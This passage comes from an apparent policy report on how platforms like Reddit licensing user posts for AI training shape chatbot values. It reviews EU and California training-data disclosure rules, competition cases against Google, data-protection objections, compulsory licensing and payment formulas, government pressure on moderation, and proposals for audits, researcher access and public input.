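A body strong enough to bargain with Google could also decide whose text models learn from. Creative Commons supports RSL's contribution option but has "significant reservations" about systems that charge crawlers. In a post quoted in The Verge's *The Creative Commons says pay-to-crawl shouldn’t be a website’s default setting*, it warns that these systems "could become new concentrations of power". Cloudflare has already shown how this might happen. It changed a default so that new sites on its network would refuse AI training unless their owners objected, and many owners never change a default.

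A licensing collective has a different problem, which is deciding whom to admit. Developers may end up paying for propaganda and machine-written pages if it admits every lawful publisher, but if it sets a quality standard, its managers decide which outlets are respectable, much as Reddit's moderators do for their forums. The News/Media Alliance notes that codes of conduct often require collecting societies not to discriminate among their members, but such a rule doesn't protect publishers that the society never admits.

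The collective's voting rules also affect how widely influence spreads. If each of 3,000 publishers had one vote, small publishers could outvote the largest, and large publishers may refuse to join on those terms. If votes followed payments, an outlet that earned 34% of the pool would have 34% of the votes, which would reproduce the concentration that the collective was meant to reduce.

These risks are a reason to design collective bodies carefully rather than to prefer private contracts, which give contributors no vote. A collective can publish its payout rules, limit managers' terms and let members leave. It could also require platforms that join on their users' behalf to ask those users first. Reddit can already count millions of votes on a post, and it could use a similar system to ask its contributors whether to license their work, to whom and on what conditions.

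## What laws and regulators can do

No law requires Reddit to ask its contributors before it licenses their posts, and no law deals directly with a platform's influence on model values. Rules written for other purposes, such as protecting copyright, competition and personal data, cover parts of the problem.

### The EU's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

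If the woman who asked about lending to her brother wanted to know whether forum posts shaped a chatbot's advice, she would learn more from the summary about a scraped forum than a licensed one. Large developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scrape, measured by the amount of content. For data licensed from rights holders, they only have to say whether they used any and tick the kinds involved. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about contracts they have signed. That reasoning fits a newspaper, but Reddit's contributors own their posts and aren't parties to its contracts.

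Another part of the form might require developers to name Reddit. It covers private third-party datasets that are not licensed by rights holders or their representatives, and developers must name the main ones if they are publicly known. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, but its user agreement lets it pass on rights to use them, so it is unclear which part of the form applies.

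The form has bigger gaps for anyone interested in model values. Developers don't have to disclose how much of their training data came from each source. For text, they only report which of three size bands their total falls into, and the highest band starts at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* points out that this band includes both xAI's Grok 4.5 and an open model with only three billion weights. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the group proposed precise figures on size and composition, but the Commission's AI Office settled for broad ranges.

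The form also leaves out "data selection practices", so a developer need not mention a quality filter based on Reddit votes. Its mandatory sections don't cover text retrieved to answer a user, although the Commission accepts that this text may significantly influence answers. No question covers how a source platform moderated its text.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to give reasons for many content removals and file those reasons in a public database. But neither law requires anyone to link these records to a model's training data.

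### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a company can complete a disclosure form while revealing little about its data deals. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI ticked a box it had added, labelled "Other", instead of "yes" or "no". It explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content, access to non-public material such as archives and metadata, or both. For a forum, metadata could mean votes or moderators' removals, but OpenAI gave no details. It named no partners and gave categories such as "community and general-interest sites" instead of listing domains.

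Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, is no more specific. It describes the most relevant domains as educational, government, legal and research websites. It doesn't mention forums or Reddit, which has had a contract with Google since 2024.

Researchers have found that most other large developers are also vague about their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search in January 2026 found only five summaries, and presents 242 measures for grading them. By August there were 39, and no developer had specified which websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

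The AI Accountability Lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lack one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
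| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

Small developers of open models got the best grades, and most of them have no secret licences to protect. Google and OpenAI, the two known buyers of Reddit's data, scored well below these developers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they filtered it. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public can't see it. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August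 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Anyone can also file a complaint through a public tool (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese financial news site Yicai).

### California's law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, looks stricter on paper. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary covering the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed any, and how they cleaned or processed the data.

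OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs. It mentions "data that we partner with third parties to access" but names no third party. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found Google's statement similarly brief and Anthropic's the most detailed of the three. xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets.

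Enforcement of California's AB 2013 is much weaker than enforcement in the EU. The law doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, so the state's attorney general would probably have to sue under a general consumer law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In the EU, a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Shen and colleagues add that honest disclosure can invite copyright or privacy suits, so a developer may rationally prefer to risk the small penalty than to disclose honestly.

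| What a reader might want to know | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer license any data? | Yes or no, but OpenAI answered "Other" | Required |
| Did it license a particular platform's data? | Usually not required | The law covers sources or owners, but OpenAI named none |
| How much of the mix came from that platform? | Not required | Not required |
| Did votes help select the text? | Not required | Perhaps, in general terms |
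| How did the platform moderate it? | Not required | Not required |
| Does the chatbot retrieve it? | Voluntary | Not required |

### Competition law and Google

Competition regulators have paid more attention to Google's use of publishers' pages than to licences for forum posts. France's regulator fined Google €250 million in March 2024, partly because Google had trained its chatbot on news articles without telling the publishers. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The investigation also covers YouTube, where the Commission is concerned that creators who upload videos must let Google train on them, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from doing so.

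The YouTube part is more relevant to platform influence because it concerns a company that hosts people's work, sets the rules for moderating it and trains its own models on it.

In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers, and out of training for AI models beyond search, without disappearing from ordinary search results. This would help sellers bargain. In the earlier example, it would raise Google's payment to Reddit from $60 million a year to $150 million. The extra money and power would go to the publisher or platform, and nothing would oblige Reddit to share either with the people who write its posts.

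In September 2025, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies in the government's search case against Google. He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data and results with qualified rivals. The shared results might help a small chatbot find recent Reddit threads that its own crawler can't reach. He did not adopt the government's proposal for a publisher opt-out.

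General competition law already applies to exclusive data licences, but a regulator would usually have to show that a contract denied rivals data they couldn't replace. Secret terms make this hard to investigate. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosing exclusive data contracts could help new companies enter the market.

Regulators have also examined the stakes that large companies hold in AI developers. The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on these partnerships in January 2025, and in March 2025 Britain's regulator found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. Both regulators focused mainly on control over developers, computing and sales. Sam Altman's stake in Reddit raises a different problem, a conflict of interest, because Reddit supplies data to OpenAI, which he runs. Company law and disclosure to investors deal with that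 better than merger rules do.

### Changed terms and the right to object

The FTC has a precedent for enforcing its February 2024 warning about quietly changed terms. In 2004 it brought a case on similar grounds against Gateway Learning, which had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held. Jia and colleagues list Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta among the companies that have nevertheless changed their terms.

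The FTC also wrote to Reddit in March 2024 about its sale and licensing of users' content for AI training. Reddit disclosed the inquiry to investors and said it didn't believe it had done anything unfair or deceptive. A successful case would probably just produce clearer notices, and people who have spent ten years on a forum may click "accept" anyway because their friends and old posts are there.

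Under European data protection law, people can object to the use of their personal data if a company justifies that use by its own "legitimate interests", as Meta does for AI training. In many circumstances, they can also ask the company to delete the data. A company that has passed the data on must normally tell the recipients about the deletion, so a Reddit user's request should reach Google and OpenAI too.

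Regulators have used these rules to stop training. In August 2024, after Ireland's data protection authority went to court, X agreed not to train Grok on Europeans' posts from the previous three months. Meta, however, notified users, offered an objection form and began training on European adults' public posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it.

A post is much harder to delete once a model has been trained on it. European regulators said in December 2024 that they could in some cases order a company to erase a model trained unlawfully. In 2021, the FTC made a photo app, Everalbum, delete algorithms built from users' pictures. But erasing a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use would be hard to justify as a proportionate response to unlawful training on one forum's posts.

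These rights are worth having because they protect people's privacy, but they have little effect on a model's values. If one in twenty contributors objects and the objectors think much like everyone else, the balance of opinion in the text stays the same. The rights also do nothing for people who read the chatbot's advice but never posted on the forum.

### Compulsory licences and who gets paid

Lawmakers disagree about whether owners should be able to refuse to let AI developers train on their content. Jurcys and Fenwick describe a bipartisan US Senate bill that would make developers liable unless they got explicit consent before training. The White House's March 2026 recommendations leave fair use to the courts and suggest that Congress explore voluntary licensing. Members of the European Parliament have pushed for a legal presumption against developers that train without paying. To rebut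 it, a developer would have to disclose what it used.

A compulsory licence takes away the owner's right to refuse but guarantees payment. An Indian government committee proposed one in December 2025. Under its proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, at rates set by a government-appointed panel. The US Copyright Office recommended in May 2025 that the government let the voluntary market develop first. If that market failed for some kinds of work, the Office favoured extended collective licensing, in which a body that represents many owners can also license the work of owners who haven't joined, unless they opt out.

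Under a compulsory copyright licence, payment would belong to the copyright owners, who for Reddit posts are the contributors. Reddit would therefore have a weaker claim to payment for the text itself. It could still charge for its live feed, because permission to copy a post doesn't oblige Reddit to deliver it.

The formula for dividing the fund would matter as much as its size. Suppose a $100 million fund has two claimants. A newspaper group has 1,000 journalists who write 50 million tokens a year and receive 60% of chatbots' citations. A forum has 10 million contributors who write 200 billion tokens and receive the other 40%.

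| Payment rule | Newspaper group | Forum contributors |
|---|---|---|
| By amount of text | $25,000 | $99.98 million |
| By citations | $60 million | $40 million |
| Equally per writer | $10,000 | $99.99 million |

Paying by amount of text would reward anyone who floods a forum with machine-written posts. Paying by citations would reward whatever chatbots already tend to cite. Paying each writer equally would require identity checks on a site where most people use pseudonyms, and each contributor would get about $10.

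Canada's Online News Act is a precedent for a fourth rule. Under the Act, Google pays news organisations C$100 million a year, divided mostly by the number of journalists they employ, which rewards reporting rather than popularity. The public broadcaster's share is capped at 7%. Meta responded to the same law by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so a payment rule can also lead platforms to drop reputable sources.

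How a developer pays for content affects whose views users hear. A developer that pays a cent each time it shows a licensed article, and nothing for a government's free propaganda, has a reason to show the propaganda. If it pays 2% of its revenue whatever it shows, it no longer has that reason. A revenue levy therefore seems better at protecting the range of sources, although it also charges developers that make little use of other people's work.

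### When governments press platforms on moderation

Governments can influence models by pressuring the platforms that supply the text, without contacting a developer. In October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Facebook had removed a group after the Justice Department contacted the company. She said people were using the group to target immigration officers in Chicago. Meta trains on public Facebook posts, so such a removal can also reduce the text available to train its models.

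Fear of removal could have a larger effect than removal itself, since self-censorship can shift a forum's balance of opinion far more. A government that made its critics nervous about posting could therefore change training text while ordering very few removals.

*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) relays the concern of Waight and colleagues that chatbots separate information from its source and so make a government's message look objective. Hardly anyone would notice pressure on moderators, which is even harder to detect than propaganda because nobody can trace a post that was never written.

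The US Constitution forbids some government pressure on companies over speech. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a state can't interfere with platforms' moderation merely to achieve what it sees as a better balance of views. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), it dismissed a challenge to officials' contacts with platforms because the users and states that sued couldn't show that the officials had probably caused their injuries. A chatbot user, who is one step further removed from the officials' actions, would find this even harder to show.

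The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms and, through its AI Office, supervises the largest AI models. There is no evidence that it has used one power to serve the other. Still, an institution that can fine a platform over its moderation and restrict a model's access to the market needs clear limits on both powers.

Some limits on government pressure would have few drawbacks. The law could require officials to publish every request they make about moderation, including informal calls, with a short delay where an investigation requires secrecy. It could require binding orders to state their legal basis in writing and allow an appeal. It could also bar governments from making contracts, merger approvals or tax relief depend on the opinions a platform allows. Courts could still order the removal of child abuse material or credible threats.

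A public body that audits a model's political positions should also have no power to tell the developer what those positions should be. The Trump administration's plan to buy only models free of "ideological bias" conflicts with this principle, because the government also decides what counts as bias.

### Proposals aimed at values

The table shows how each of the five main views would probably respond to proposals that deal with values more directly. Most entries are inferences, since few people on any side have discussed these proposals.

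| Proposal | Gatekeeper | Developer | Rights-holder | Open-access | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish deals and source weights | For | For, if it covers post-training | For disclosing use, wary of disclosing prices | For | For |
| Audit models after large changes | For | For, since it tests the finished model | Mostly neutral | For, if small developers are exempt | For |
| Give researchers access | For | For access to models | Wary of free copies | For | For |
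| Give moderators and contributors a say | For contributors, wary of moderators | Sees little need | Against limits on owners | Wary if they withhold text | Strongly for |
| Seek public input into post-training | For | Strongly for | Mostly neutral | For, but would rather have more developers | For |

A public register could list each large licence's buyer, seller, dates, permitted uses, any exclusivity terms and the data fields delivered. This would take developers and platforms a few days' work per contract. It would show, for example, whether Google receives data on moderators' removals.

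Source weights are more sensitive because they reveal how a company builds its models. A single percentage per source would also mislead. In the family-loan example, a forum supplied 0.37% of all the text but 27% of the text on that subject. Olmo 3's developers sorted pages into 24 topics, so a useful disclosure might give the shares of the 20 largest sources in each topic, or 480 numbers. Developers already need much of this information to choose a training mixture.

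Publishing the weights would let outsiders identify the sources and subjects worth testing, though it would not by itself change a model's values. It would also show propagandists which forums to target. Delaying publication by a year would reduce that risk, and most researchers could wait that long.

**Auditing models.** A licence above some value could trigger an audit, as could a major change in a platform's rules, such as closing a group of forums. Small rule changes happen too often across thousands of forums for anyone to audit them all. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in how often a model advises against a family loan would take about 1,500 independent answers before the change and 1,500 after. Collecting the answers is cheap, but writing good questions and checking the answers would cost much more.

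A before-and-after audit can't separate the licence's effects from those of the developer's other changes. A better audit would have the developer repeat the last 1% of pretraining without the new source, then apply the same post-training to both copies. If the pretraining run cost $100 million, the repeat would cost about $1 million, plus the extra post-training. This would detect effects from late in training, when Tice and colleagues found that small amounts of text had the most influence, but it would miss effects from earlier in training.

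The AI Office may already have the power to order such a test, but only to check compliance or investigate serious risks to society. A change in advice about brothers is unlikely to count as such a risk. Audits also need lasting funding. According to Shen and colleagues, US food regulators found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and later stopped random checks.

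**Researcher access.** The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. By early 2026 the Commission had put Facebook, X and Wikipedia on its list of such platforms, but not Reddit. Extending the law to cover any platform that sells data for AI training would replace some of what researchers will lose when Reddit's public API closes. Reddit would have to pay for secure access and privacy checks, but its licence fees could cover part of the cost.

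Researchers could answer different questions if they had access to training data. Shen and colleagues describe a system that checks whether a document is in the training set. Researchers could submit 1,000 posts that moderators removed and 1,000 they kept, then compare how many from each group the developer had used. The two groups should match in age and subject, since old posts are more likely to be in any collection.

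A random sample would show the overall mix. With 100,000 documents, researchers could estimate a 0.37% share to within about 0.04 percentage points. But only about 27 of those documents would concern family loans in the earlier example, so studying narrow subjects would take millions of documents or a targeted search. Researchers could do this work inside the developer's systems without taking copies.

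Even full access to data wouldn't settle what values a model has. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can correct for unrepresentative data later in training, and that representative data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model.

The law could require a platform to consult its moderators and contributors before selling contributors' posts, or to give them a vote. Letting them set conditions on the sale would affect model values more than giving them a share of the fee. They might forbid developers from using votes on posts as preference labels, or require a licensed feed to include well-argued posts that express minority views.

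The vote would cost Reddit little to run, but losing it would be expensive because the company expected $118.9 million from long-term contracts in 2026. If each comment carried a vote, the busiest fifth of commenters would control the result. One vote per person would be fairer but would need protection against fake accounts. Giving moderators a separate veto would make them gatekeepers, a role critics already suspect them of playing.

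If contributors formed a body to bargain over prices, competition law might treat it as a cartel. The EU's 2022 guidelines allow some collective bargaining by self-employed people who work alone, but someone who posts on Reddit for fun doesn't fit that description well. Lawmakers would probably need to write an explicit exemption.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested public input into post-training. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Their rules and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly half. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

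Paying 1,000 people $50 each for two hours would cost $50,000, a trivial sum for a large developer, although running the process and retraining would add to that. Participants' input would shape the stage of training that developers control most deliberately, so it could reduce the influence of any forum, licensed or scraped. It would also include the views of people who use chatbots but never post online.

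Developers do not have to follow the result, however, and whoever writes the questions can steer it. Broad principles may also leave much of a forum's influence in place. Most people would agree that a chatbot should give balanced advice, but they may disagree about what that means in the case of a man who never repaid his last loan. A panel chosen by lot, independent of the company and the government, could judge a few hundred such cases, and developers could use its majority and minority judgements as training examples.
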